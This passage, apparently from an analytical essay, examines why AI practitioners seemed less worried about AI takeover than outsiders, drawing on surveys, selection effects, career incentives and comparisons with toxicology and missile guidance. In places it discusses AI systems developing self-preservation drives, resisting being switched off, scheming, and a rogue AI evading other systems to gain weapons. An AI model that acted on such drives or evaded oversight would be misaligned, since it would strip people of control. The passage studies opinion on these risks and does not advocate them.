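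The groups disagreed least about self-preservation, the claim closest to instrumental convergence. Safety researchers agreed with it only slightly more than academics and people in industry did. The groups disagreed far more about whether people could always turn a machine off. So academics and people in industry did not generally reject the idea that advanced machines would develop a drive to preserve themselves, but they were more confident that people could keep such machines under control.

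Field also asked how well respondents knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. His table gives, for each term, the share who had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

| Term | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than people) | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% |
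| Coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 80% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression (a standard method for predicting categories) | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimization (choosing the model with the least error on the training data) | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields (a way to represent how variables depend on one another) | 41% | 44% |

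In Field's table, 37% knew at least a little about instrumental convergence and 63% did not. The abstract incorrectly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that figure counts only those who knew the idea well or fairly well. The 63% is the better measure of unfamiliarity, though it combines people who had never heard the term with people who recognized it but knew nothing more.

To test whether the arguments changed opinions, Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. One, by Russell, was about the difficulty of giving machines the right goals. Another was a vivid scenario of rapid AI progress by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The third was an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that focused on other technologies. The fourth, used as the comparison, was a WIRED article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction. Respondents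 then rated the statements again.

Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Respondents liked Russell's text best. If skepticism came mostly from never having encountered the arguments, one might expect a clear explanation from a respected computer scientist to raise concern more. But the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

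Some readers had specific objections. One complained that the text extrapolated "naively from a graph" and pointed out that transistors could not keep shrinking forever. Field concludes that skepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises. He also takes the texts' small effect as a sign that people's worldviews are robust. These two ideas are hard to reconcile, because if people remain skeptical after reading the arguments, their skepticism does not depend on being unfamiliar with them.

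### Whether unfamiliarity caused the doubt

In Field's sample, people who knew the safety terms were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Of those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. But people who were already worried may have read more and learned the terms that way.

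Safety researchers also account for part of the difference. They made up 9.3% of the sample, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded Field's survey. Their published averages are consistent with a group of seven, in which case an average of 1.29 on the item about turning AI off means none of them agreed. If all seven were among the 20 to 25 people who knew scalable oversight well, leaving them out would raise the 15% to between 20% and 25%. A gap would remain, but it would depend on fewer than twenty people who knew the term well.

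A vocabulary test is also an imperfect measure of whether someone has considered an idea. More than 40% of Field's respondents were unfamiliar with the term "empirical risk minimization", which means training a model by reducing its error on examples, though many of them must have done this. Someone could likewise have thought about whether a robot would protect its off switch without knowing the term "instrumental convergence". 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation would emerge, while 63% had little or no familiarity with the term, so at least roughly one in seven held the belief despite that unfamiliarity.

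The explanation is weakest for the most famous skeptics. LeCun had debated Russell in detail, and Andrew Ng had once written a paper with him, so even if they were wrong, they were not simply uninformed. There is much better evidence that ordinary researchers were unfamiliar with the arguments. Whether that unfamiliarity was a mistake depends on how plausible the danger looked. A physicist can ignore a new perpetual motion machine without studying it because a well-tested law rules it out. No such law ruled out machines that escape human control, so AI researchers had less excuse for ignoring the question. But a researcher who sincerely thought such machines were centuries away had little reason to study it even briefly.

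### The reply that outsiders did not know machine learning

Practitioners could make the same complaint about the people warning them. Field found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, and that safety researchers struggled most with difficult terms such as Markov random fields. Roman Yampolskiy, whom Field quotes, is right that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert, but a cybersecurity expert also needs to understand software.

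People worried about AI risk had also left some of their own arguments unexamined. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* presents the views of a researcher who considered work on AI among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but who thought the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny for the effort going into the problem. Apart from Bostrom's book and essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, Garfinkel found very little writing on how an AI accident could threaten humanity's existence. A practitioner who looked for a thorough, independently checked version of the case would therefore not have found one.

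Conitzer had a similar experience in October 2026 at a meeting organized by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. His working group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to let AI systems design their own successors. The proposals ranged from fixing security holes to making sure that AI would not use space probes to take over most of the universe. He thinks the answers differed so widely because some members pictured a better version of today's AI, while others pictured machines that people could no longer understand. He wasn't sure who had given much thought to which future was more likely.

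Unfamiliarity with the arguments can explain why practitioners were more skeptical than outside scientists only if the outsiders knew them better. Hawking, Tegmark and Rees knew the arguments, and all three were involved with organizations that studied catastrophic risks. But a typical physicist or mathematician in 2015 had no more reason to read Bostrom than a machine learning researcher did, and was probably less likely to hear him speak at a conference.

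## The view that the pattern came from who entered the field

A selection effect can produce a gap in opinion between practitioners and everyone else if people's opinions, or traits that go with them, affect which group they end up in.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 students, half are worried about AI takeover. If 10% of the worried students and 30% of the others go into machine learning, the field will have 50 worried members and 150 unworried ones, so 25% will be worried. Of the other 800 students, 450 will be worried, or about 56%. In a survey, the people in machine learning would be less than half as likely to be worried as the other students, even though nobody had changed their mind.

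The example assumes many worried students, and there were probably few before Nick Bostrom's book came out in 2014. If only 20 of the 1,000 had been worried, and all 20 had avoided the field, 2.5% of the people outside it would have been worried and none of the people inside. This kind of avoidance can't have produced a large gap among people who chose their careers in the 1990s.

Temperament could explain more of the pattern. Students who like building things and distrust speculation may prefer machine learning to philosophy, and may also be quicker to dismiss a story about superhuman machines when they first hear it. In that case, their work would not have caused their skepticism. This fits Jacob Steinhardt's description of engineers and philosophers, but it is a guess about what people were like before they entered the field. David Krueger would be an exception, since he was already worried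 about AI risk when he began studying deep learning in 2013.

### Researchers who leave or get a new label

Worried people who do enter the field may later leave it, or may stay but no longer be classified as practitioners. If 30 of the 50 worried members in the example become AI safety researchers, and a surveyor stops counting them as practitioners, only 20 of the remaining 170 are worried, and the worried share falls from 25% to about 12%.

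The effect depends on how many people the new label covers. Safety researchers made up less than a tenth of the sample in Field's survey, so leaving them out would raise average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated only from 3.13 to about 3.3 on a five-point scale.

How researchers are classified matters much more in the survey by Müller and Bostrom, who grouped researchers on artificial general intelligence with philosophers and theorists. Weighted by the number of answers, that combined group gave catastrophe an average chance of about 22%, compared with 7% for the two mainstream groups. If the general intelligence researchers, most of whom did technical work, count as practitioners instead, the practitioners' average rises to about 17% and the remaining theorists' average is 18%, so the gap nearly vanishes. But this regrouping overcorrects, because general intelligence researchers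 responded at such a high rate that they would make up more than half of the survey's practitioners, though they were a small minority in the field.

Surveys of conference authors also miss worried researchers who don't publish. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Krueger once asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. They tended to answer that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were too busy. Jacob Hilton, who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, told the same outlet that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time for writing, so the belief that worries some researchers can also keep them out of the surveys. In the 2010s, there were too few worried researchers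 who didn't publish to move the median of a survey of hundreds, but they included some of the most worried people with technical skills.

### The physicists nobody asked

Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark, Frank Wilczek and Martin Rees gave the impression that physicists and astronomers were alarmed about AI. But all four chose to speak, and colleagues who had never thought about the subject would have had little reason to say so. If only one in a thousand people in a discipline of 50,000 feared AI takeover, that would still be 50 people, enough to write newspaper articles, found an institute and fill a conference.

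People who find a danger implausible seldom raise the subject first. Some skeptical outsiders, such as the philosopher John Searle and the psychologist Steven Pinker, did speak up, but they were responding to other people's warnings.

A fair test would be to send the AI Impacts questions to a random sample of authors from physics or mathematics journals. If their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome were 1%, ordinary machine learning practitioners would have been more worried than ordinary physicists or mathematicians all along. This filter probably did more than any other to create the belief that outsiders were more worried, because it would do so even if opinion in the two fields were identical.

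Movement between fields also complicates the comparison. Some physicists and mathematicians who became worried about AI went to work on it, which left fewer worried people in their old fields and added to the number in AI.

### Who answers a survey

If 10% of a field is worried, and worried people are twice as likely to fill in a questionnaire about the future of AI, they will make up 18% of the respondents. This response bias would make practitioners look more worried than they are, so it can't explain their reputation for skepticism and may even have hidden some of their skepticism.

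Grace and colleagues left the topic out of their 2016 survey invitation. They also collected background information on 399 researchers who had not responded, to compare them with those who had. This comparison can reveal that respondents are younger or less often cited, but it may miss differences in their views on AI takeover, because two people with the same age and citation count can disagree completely about it.

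To check whether skeptics were staying away from their survey, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people at random from two of the groups who hadn't responded and sent them personal emails explaining why an answer mattered. Three replied. Two of them were highly cited AI authors, and they gave earlier dates for high-level machine intelligence than was typical of their group, which doesn't support the idea that skeptics were staying away. But Müller and Bostrom compared only dates, not opinions about danger, and three people who replied under pressure are a poor guide to the 25 who didn't.

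The direction of the bias can also depend on which practitioners are of interest. Zhang and colleagues found that academic researchers were more likely than others to answer their 2019 survey. Such a survey underrepresents company staff, who were doing a growing share of the most advanced work.

### Founders who feared what they were building

By the same arithmetic, the people closest to AI can be the most worried. In the earlier example, 50 of the 200 people in machine learning were worried. If a new company that says it will try to build extremely powerful AI safely attracts 40% of the worried researchers and 4% of the rest, it will have 20 worried employees and six unworried ones. That makes 77% of its staff worried, compared with 17% of the researchers who stayed where they were and 56% of the people who never entered the field. Closeness then goes with more worry when it means access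 to the newest models, even though it still goes with less worry when it means working in machine learning.

A worried person might join such a company because they think someone will build the technology anyway and would rather careful people did it. The company will also put off anyone who thinks the goal is impossible. That leaves people who expect powerful AI, some hopeful, some afraid, and many both.

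In a 2011 interview, about a year after he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg called AI his number one risk for the century and gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He said the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI was maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He also doubted that people could make such a system safe before they understood how it would work. On that view, building AI and making it safe have to go together, which helps explain how someone so worried could be trying to build it.

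In a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". His main reason was a version of instrumental convergence, and he recommended Bostrom's book. He noted that most people working in the field felt such machines were many years away. He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept that such machines would be dangerous but assume they would never arrive or were definitely very far off. *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, a repost on the online forum LessWrong, notes that he wrote this before OpenAI existed. He co-founded the company that December.

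Altman had been a student in Stanford's AI lab, but by 2015 he was running a program that invested in startups, so he was not a typical practitioner. When he became head of OpenAI, its leadership gained someone who had worried about AI risk before he had any special access to the company's models.

Legg's and Altman's statements show what they believed, but not that fear was their reason for starting a company. Anthropic came closer to stating a motive. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and the company wrote in a 2023 account of its views on safety that they did so because they thought AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution had, and they were not confident that this would go well.

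Founders have an interest in appearing careful. Transformer describes "safety-washing," in which company leaders warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the right people to build the technology. This motive would better explain warnings from a company selling AI in 2023 than those from Legg in 2011 or Altman in early 2015, when neither had an AI product to sell. A founder's beliefs are also weak evidence of what the staff believe once a company has grown to thousands of people, many of whom came for the pay or the research.

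### How the AI safety field recruited

Recruitment became more organized as concern about AI spread. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined the community's online forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. In their account, recruiting people and producing research reinforced each other.

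They illustrate this with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, decides to work on AI risk and takes a job building language models at a technology company. This person is very close to AI by discipline, hands-on building and probably access. A survey of the company would count this person as one more worried practitioner, even though the worry came before the job.

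Ahmed said on the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that recruits had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. Many wanted a place where they could discuss these ideas without stigma. The job board of 80,000 Hours, a career website that grew out of effective altruism, listed positions at OpenAI and Anthropic as ways to reduce the risk. The site ranked problems by how important, solvable and neglected they were, so the fewer machine learning researchers took AI takeover seriously, the stronger the case for a worried student to enter the field.

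The number of recruits has since grown much larger. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a program that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

Ahmed criticizes the standards of evidence that the field developed. Researchers posted work on forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it. She also thinks the field defined safety so loosely that it is hard to point to measurable successes. Even people who worked on the problem professionally still had to earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who compare studies of scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue their own aims, with attempts 50 years ago to teach language to apes. They warn that people who are already worried may read too much into what a system does.

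Part of this criticism applies to machine learning generally, where researchers of all opinions now post papers online before peer review. Unusual recruitment makes agreement among safety researchers weaker evidence for their beliefs, since many joined because they already agreed, but it does not make those beliefs false. Agreement among unworried practitioners is also weaker evidence, to the extent that doubt about AI takeover made them more comfortable entering the field.

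### Telling selection from persuasion

To separate selection from persuasion, researchers would have to survey the same students before they chose a career and again several years later. The table shows what the results of such a survey would be in two extreme cases.

| Share who are worried | Future practitioners, before entry | Same people, years later | Everyone else, before | Everyone else, years later |
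|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 25% | 25% | 56% | 56% |
| Persuasion alone | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

A survey taken only at the end would give much the same results in both cases. The study also has to include people who chose other careers, because news about AI may change everyone's mind at once.

The closest existing data come from Zhang and colleagues, who matched the answers of 49 researchers surveyed in both 2016 and 2019. All of them had published at a top conference before the first survey, so their answers can't show what entering the field did. As a group, they moved their forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence from 2062 to 2076, but with so few respondents this could easily be random variation. For the question about catastrophe, Zhang and colleagues pooled these researchers with new respondents and did not report whether individuals had become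 more worried. The researchers who answered again were also less likely to have taken their first degree in Asia (14%, compared with 29% of those who didn't answer again), and researchers educated there tend to expect powerful AI sooner.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a larger project, a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts every month. In 2026 the organizers repeated a question they had first asked in summer 2025, about AI's effect on society by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). Repeating questions can show whether experts change their minds as AI advances. But the experts had chosen their careers before the panel began, so their forecasts don't show what they believed before they entered the field.

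Selection can't be the whole explanation, because some researchers changed their views well after entering the field. Bart Selman co-chaired the skeptical AAAI panel in 2009 and took the risk more seriously five years later. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had worked on neural networks for decades before they became alarmed.

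## The view that careers and money shaped opinion

Yoshua Bengio knew the arguments for concern years before they changed his mind. He read Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* before it came out and followed its reasoning about machines whose aims differ from people's. He writes in his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he understood the danger intellectually but "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally". He was "somehow looking the other way" and still felt good about his research.

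His account illustrates the incentive explanation, which holds that people tend to find reasons to think a technology is safe when their income, standing and sense of doing good depend on it. They can do this without lying, because motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusions one would like to be true, can lead them to check unwelcome claims more closely than welcome ones. Suppose a researcher reads ten reassuring papers and ten worrying ones of equal quality, but looks for mistakes only in the worrying ones. The researcher will find mistakes only there and sincerely conclude that the case for worry is weaker.

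Money probably had little influence on Bengio, who stayed at a university. But he had built his identity around giving society something useful, and he told TIME that changing his mind felt like learning that he had been building a bomb. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he adds that great uncertainty makes it easy for developers to convince themselves that they will solve the safety problem. Engineers who are too optimistic about a bridge find out when they test it, but a team that expects to make superhuman AI safe later can go years without seeing anything that contradicts that belief.

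However, people are poor judges of their own past motives, and Bengio's essay also contains a simpler explanation. Before ChatGPT, he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and that nobody could design safety measures for machines of an unknown kind. If he had been right about the timeline, his lack of urgency would have been reasonable. His career and self-image were much the same in early 2023 as in 2019, so they can't explain why he became alarmed when he did. New evidence about the technology can explain the timing, though his attachment to his work may be why he needed so much of it.

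In January 2026 Bengio applied the same idea to frontier labs. He told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that many lab leaders share his concerns but believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good. He called this "motivated cognition" and said he had experienced it in his own research. By then he had founded LawZero, a nonprofit whose backers include the Gates Foundation and two funders of work on existential risk. He said his optimism had risen "by a big margin", even though that funding might have given him a reason to stay alarmed. But he was optimistic about the method LawZero was developing, so his optimism could also have served his interests.

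### What companies and researchers gain from doubt

Motivated reasoning affects what people believe, but companies can also encourage public doubt regardless of what their staff believe. From the 1950s, tobacco companies told the public that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused cancer, which gave governments a reason not to regulate cigarettes. ExxonMobil later cast doubt on climate science that its own scientists had confirmed. AI companies could use the same tactic, perhaps more easily, because nobody can yet observe a superhuman machine and many of the people best able to judge the danger work for companies that regulation would restrict.

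There is little sign that AI companies ran such campaigns before ChatGPT, but at least one executive had a motive to. According to *Genius Makers*, a history of deep learning by the journalist Cade Metz, Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting with him, Yann LeCun and other Facebook researchers in 2014 to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. Metz writes that Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI. This is evidence of Zuckerberg's motive, but LeCun may have fully believed his own arguments.

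University researchers, who remembered the AI winters, had a different interest in protecting their field's funding. In 1973, for example, Britain's Science Research Council sharply cut its support for AI after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill. Dismissing superhuman machines as fantasy helped guard against such cuts. Companies selling AI have more reason to call their technology harmless than to call it weak. If these incentives shaped opinion, academics should mainly doubt that powerful AI is coming, while company staff should mainly doubt that it is dangerous. Severin Field's survey found this pattern, but had too few industry respondents to settle the matter.

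If academics were skeptical of AI risk because they had to defend their field's value, that motive should have weakened once deep learning succeeded. Concern among conference authors did rise between 2016 and 2022, but better AI could have caused this without any change in incentives.

Researchers also care what their colleagues think of them. Sara Hooker, who led the research nonprofit Cohere for AI, thought talk of extinction was getting too much attention. But she told VentureBeat that at a major machine learning conference in May 2023, the few researchers who talked about existential threats felt marginalized. In the same article, Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face complained that the attention paid to extinction put social pressure on researchers who studied present harms. Both could be right, because a view can be unpopular at conferences while dominating the news.

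### Warnings as fundraising, lobbying and advertising

Skeptics made a similar accusation against the people issuing warnings. In May 2023, hundreds of experts and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* suggested in its headline that the statement might be "more of the same hype".

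Tom Dietterich, the former AAAI president, told VentureBeat that organizations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Life Institute get their funding by convincing donors that the danger is real. He didn't question their sincerity, and he said that researchers like him also get funding by convincing agencies and companies that better AI will bring benefits. In his view, the difference was that researchers had delivered concrete advances while the warnings remained vague. The complaint about vagueness is reasonable, but even a group that had prevented a catastrophe would have few concrete results to show.

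Andrew Ng was harsher when he told a US Senate forum in late 2023, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, that some people were sincere but that there were "numerous incentives to create hype around AI fear". He said nonprofits could raise money to fight "phantoms", individuals could gain visibility and speaking fees, and large companies could use fear to win rules that kept out competitors. He had already told an Australian newspaper, according to Business Insider, that some big companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify.

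This last accusation is one of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. A company may welcome a rule that costs it money if it costs its rivals proportionately more. For example, if a license and the required reports cost $10 million a year, a company with $1 billion in revenue spends 1% of that revenue on them, while a startup with $5 million can't operate.

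In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in his newsletter, Ng adds that investors may conclude that a technology powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot. He has also seen people make mild warnings, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist. Some then feel obliged to stay consistent with their earlier statements. This is motivated reasoning toward alarm rather than skepticism, and it requires no more dishonesty than the kind Bengio describes. Ng also has a financial interest, since he invests in AI startups, which may benefit from free models and light regulation.

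### How the predictions compare

The two accusations lead to different predictions about what people will do when their circumstances change.

| | If interests breed doubt | If warnings are marketing |
|---|---|---|
| People who leave an AI company | Warn more openly | Have less reason to warn |
| Leaders facing costly regulation | Play down the danger | Stop warning, or oppose the rules |
| Companies that profit most from AI | Play down the danger | Warn at least as loudly as others |

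In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, in a report that Willison quotes on his blog, revealed that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives. Those who refused to sign could lose all the equity they had earned, probably worth millions of dollars. According to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, Altman replied that the company had never enforced the provision and that he had not known about it.

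Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. He risked losing equity that TIME valued at about $2 million and that he estimated was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He then joined other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in publishing *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which listed loss of control and possible human extinction among the risks. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes their claim that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

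Another signer, Saunders (2024), told the US Senate that he had resigned from OpenAI because he no longer trusted AI companies to make responsible decisions by themselves. Two years later, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic helped set off the public alarm that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes.

A warning is better evidence of sincerity when it costs the speaker money. As an invented example, suppose half the people who might warn are sincere, half are only marketing, and 80% of each group would warn if it were free. A warning then leaves the chance that the speaker is sincere at 50%. But if warning costs $2 million, and 80% of the sincere people but only 20% of the marketers would still do it, a warning raises that chance to 80%. For the same reason, Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is more informative than an executive's signature on a statement.

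The marketing accusation doesn't fit these cases well, at least as an explanation of employees' warnings. The cases show that money can keep people quiet, but not that it changes what they believe. People who resign in protest are also unusual. A former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who had just started a company, told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up equity was a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he worried about what would happen to it. He suspected that most of his former colleagues didn't dwell on theirs. If he was right, they weren't consciously trading safety for money, but motivated reasoning can be unconscious.

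Company leaders' behavior gives the marketing accusation more support. In spring 2023 Altman repeatedly called for regulation but threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's planned AI rules. He then partly withdrew the threat, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed binding safety duties on developers of the largest models, and the governor vetoed it. That September, Altman published an essay about the future of AI that did not mention extinction and named only one specific downside, disruption to jobs.

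Softer warnings also fit the opposite accusation. As OpenAI grew, its leaders had more to lose from regulation and therefore more reason to convince themselves that the danger was small. Altman may also have become more optimistic because ChatGPT mostly did what people asked. His public statements alone can't show which of these happened.

Several leaders of the largest technology companies have dismissed fears about AI, which is a problem for the claim that fear sells it. In 2016 Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he had never worried about the technology. Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large models, so Huang would have had as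 much reason as anyone to spread fear of extinction if that fear sold AI.

Conitzer thinks doubt about AI companies' claims is healthy, especially when some may soon go public at very high valuations, but he wonders whether any company would market a product by how much damage it can do. He also has the impression that many employees who warn about AI are entirely sincere. Ng's remark about investors partly answers his question about marketing, since a young company seeking money and attention may gain more from dramatic claims than Microsoft would.

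### Why a motive does not refute an argument

Almost any opinion can be explained by a career or financial incentive. A professor might dismiss the risk to protect the field's reputation, or warn about it to attract donors. An executive might oppose regulation to avoid its costs, or support it to burden competitors. Each of these explanations is sometimes true. But if the same theory could have explained the opposite opinion just as easily, the fact that it fits this one is little reason to believe it.

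Even a proven motive would not refute the argument. MIRI made a similar point in a 2017 reply to a critic who thought people worried about AI looked like cranks. It said the speaker's appearance should count for much less once someone has heard the argument. The same holds for a speaker's funding. MIRI depends on donors who fear AI, but readers can check its reasoning without trusting it, just as they can check the arithmetic for Russell's coffee robot.

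A speaker's motives matter more when listeners can't check a claim themselves. If a frontier lab reports that an unreleased model is safe or frighteningly capable, outsiders have to rely partly on the lab's honesty, so they have good reason to ask what the lab stands to gain and to want an independent test.

Ng says he prefers to argue about the merits of policies because people's motives are hard to guess. In his Senate statement, he roughly estimates the chance that AI will take over and wipe out humanity within 100 years. He gives less than 0.1% to a leading AI system going rogue with a goal that involves killing everyone, less than 1% to other AI systems failing to expose or stop it, and less than 1% to it gaining the means. Multiplying these limits gives one in 10 million. Ng calls the calculation hypothetical, and critics can challenge each number without knowing anything about his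 investments. The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If each step had a 10% chance, it would be one in 1,000, or 10,000 times as high. The second and third figures also have to assume that the earlier steps have happened, and a system able to evade other AI systems would probably be better than most at getting hold of weapons.

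## How closeness and concern are related in other technologies

In AI, most of the people with a stake in the technology are also the people who know it best, so it is hard to separate the effects of knowledge from those of incentives. Other technologies offer more varied evidence. Social scientists have surveyed specialists with different employers and training about chemicals, nuclear waste and climate change, and some older disputes ended long enough ago that it is now clear who was right.

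### The certainty trough

In *Inventing Accuracy*, a study of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1990) drew on 140 interviews with guidance engineers, military officers and officials. Among other things, he examined how sure people were that the missiles would hit their targets. Nobody could fully check whether they would, because American test missiles flew over the Pacific, while in a war they would have flown over the Arctic.

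The result can be drawn as a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology. Uncertainty is fairly high among the engineers, who were closest and knew how many judgments went into each accuracy figure. It dips in the middle, forming the "certainty trough", among people who were committed to the missiles and relied on the figures but had not produced them. It is highest among those furthest away, who distrusted the program or preferred a rival technology. Barry Goldwater, for example, made doubts about missiles an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign.

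*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) used the curve to correct the assumption that the people closest to a technology trust it most and people who know little about it fear it. The curve illustrates a general pattern and was not plotted from measurements.

Harry Collins, a sociologist who began studying the search for gravitational waves in 1972, uses a related slogan, "distance lends enchantment". In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), he explains that scientific work looks more decisively perfect, or more decisively wrong, to people further away from it. If a second team fails to reproduce a finding, the finding may be false or the team may have done the experiment badly. Specialists can argue for years about which is true, because experiments depend on skills that are hard to write down, while a newspaper reader sees only that the experiment failed.

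However, the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modelers and found that they were sometimes less able than the people using their models to see the models' flaws. She also found it hard to say who counted as a producer and who as a user.

### From confidence to fear

MacKenzie and Collins studied confidence that something works, which is different from fear of what it will do. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites MacKenzie's work for the prediction that people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than people one stage removed. However, less certainty could mean either more fear or less.

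Even in the missile debate, doubts about accuracy led to different conclusions. A student paper on MIT OpenCourseWare quotes MacKenzie's observation that people used this uncertainty to argue for bombers, for canceling the MX missile and for larger warheads.

Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, extended the argument about closeness from certainty to hopes for the future, using the example of transplanting animal organs into people. The patient's body might reject the organ, and an animal disease might spread to humans. A surgeon who expects nearly every organ to fail has little hope for the technology, but may also worry less about an epidemic, since few patients would keep the organs for long.

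AI takeover likewise requires AI to become powerful enough and people to fail to control it. These invented figures show how confidence about each part affects the overall risk:

| | AI becomes powerful enough | Control then fails | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, unsure about both | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| Executive, sure of the product | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Distant critic who thinks AI is hype | 5% | 60% | 3% |
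| Distant critic who believes the hype | 80% | 60% | 48% |

The executive is in the certainty trough. The two critics are equally far from the technology, but their levels of fear differ by a factor of sixteen. To predict fear from the trough, one has to assume which kind of confidence changes with distance. People one step removed should worry least if only confidence in control changes, and most if only confidence that AI will become powerful does.

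The famous skeptics Arthur Samuel and Yann LeCun fit the theory poorly, since they built learning systems and sounded very sure of themselves. A defender could reply that nobody had built a superhuman machine, so everyone was at least one step removed from knowledge about controlling one. That may be true, but if defenders can change people's place on the curve after hearing their opinions, no opinion could count as evidence against the theory.

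### Toxicologists and their employers

Evidence about perceived danger itself comes from toxicology, where some specialists work for the companies whose products they assess. For *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and 262 members of the public in Portland, Oregon. The full article appeared in 1992 under Neil's other surname, Kraus.

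The public was far more worried than toxicologists were, and four in ten people said they did everything they could to avoid contact with chemicals. Laypeople tended to treat even a tiny exposure to a toxic substance as harmful, while toxicologists considered the dose. The toxicologists were right that the dose matters, so in this case they worried less partly because they knew more.

Toxicologists' views also differed by employer. Those in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. They were somewhat more confident that animal tests predict effects in humans, but tended to be less confident that a test result applied to people when it indicated that a chemical caused cancer.

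It can be reasonable to trust reassuring results more than alarming ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 chemicals cause cancer in humans, and an animal test is right 90% of the time. The test will correctly flag 45 chemicals and wrongly flag 95, so only about a third of its alarms will be true, compared with more than 99% of its all-clears. But this arithmetic is the same for all toxicologists, so it doesn't explain why their views differ by employer. That difference looks more like the motivated reasoning Yoshua Bengio described, though people who already thought chemicals were safe may also have been more willing to work for chemical companies.

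The finding also held outside the United States. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* reports that British toxicologists in industry had more favorable attitudes toward chemicals than those in universities. In Canada, *Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) found that toxicologists' technical judgments varied with their employer, gender and worldview.

### Physicists, biologists and nuclear waste

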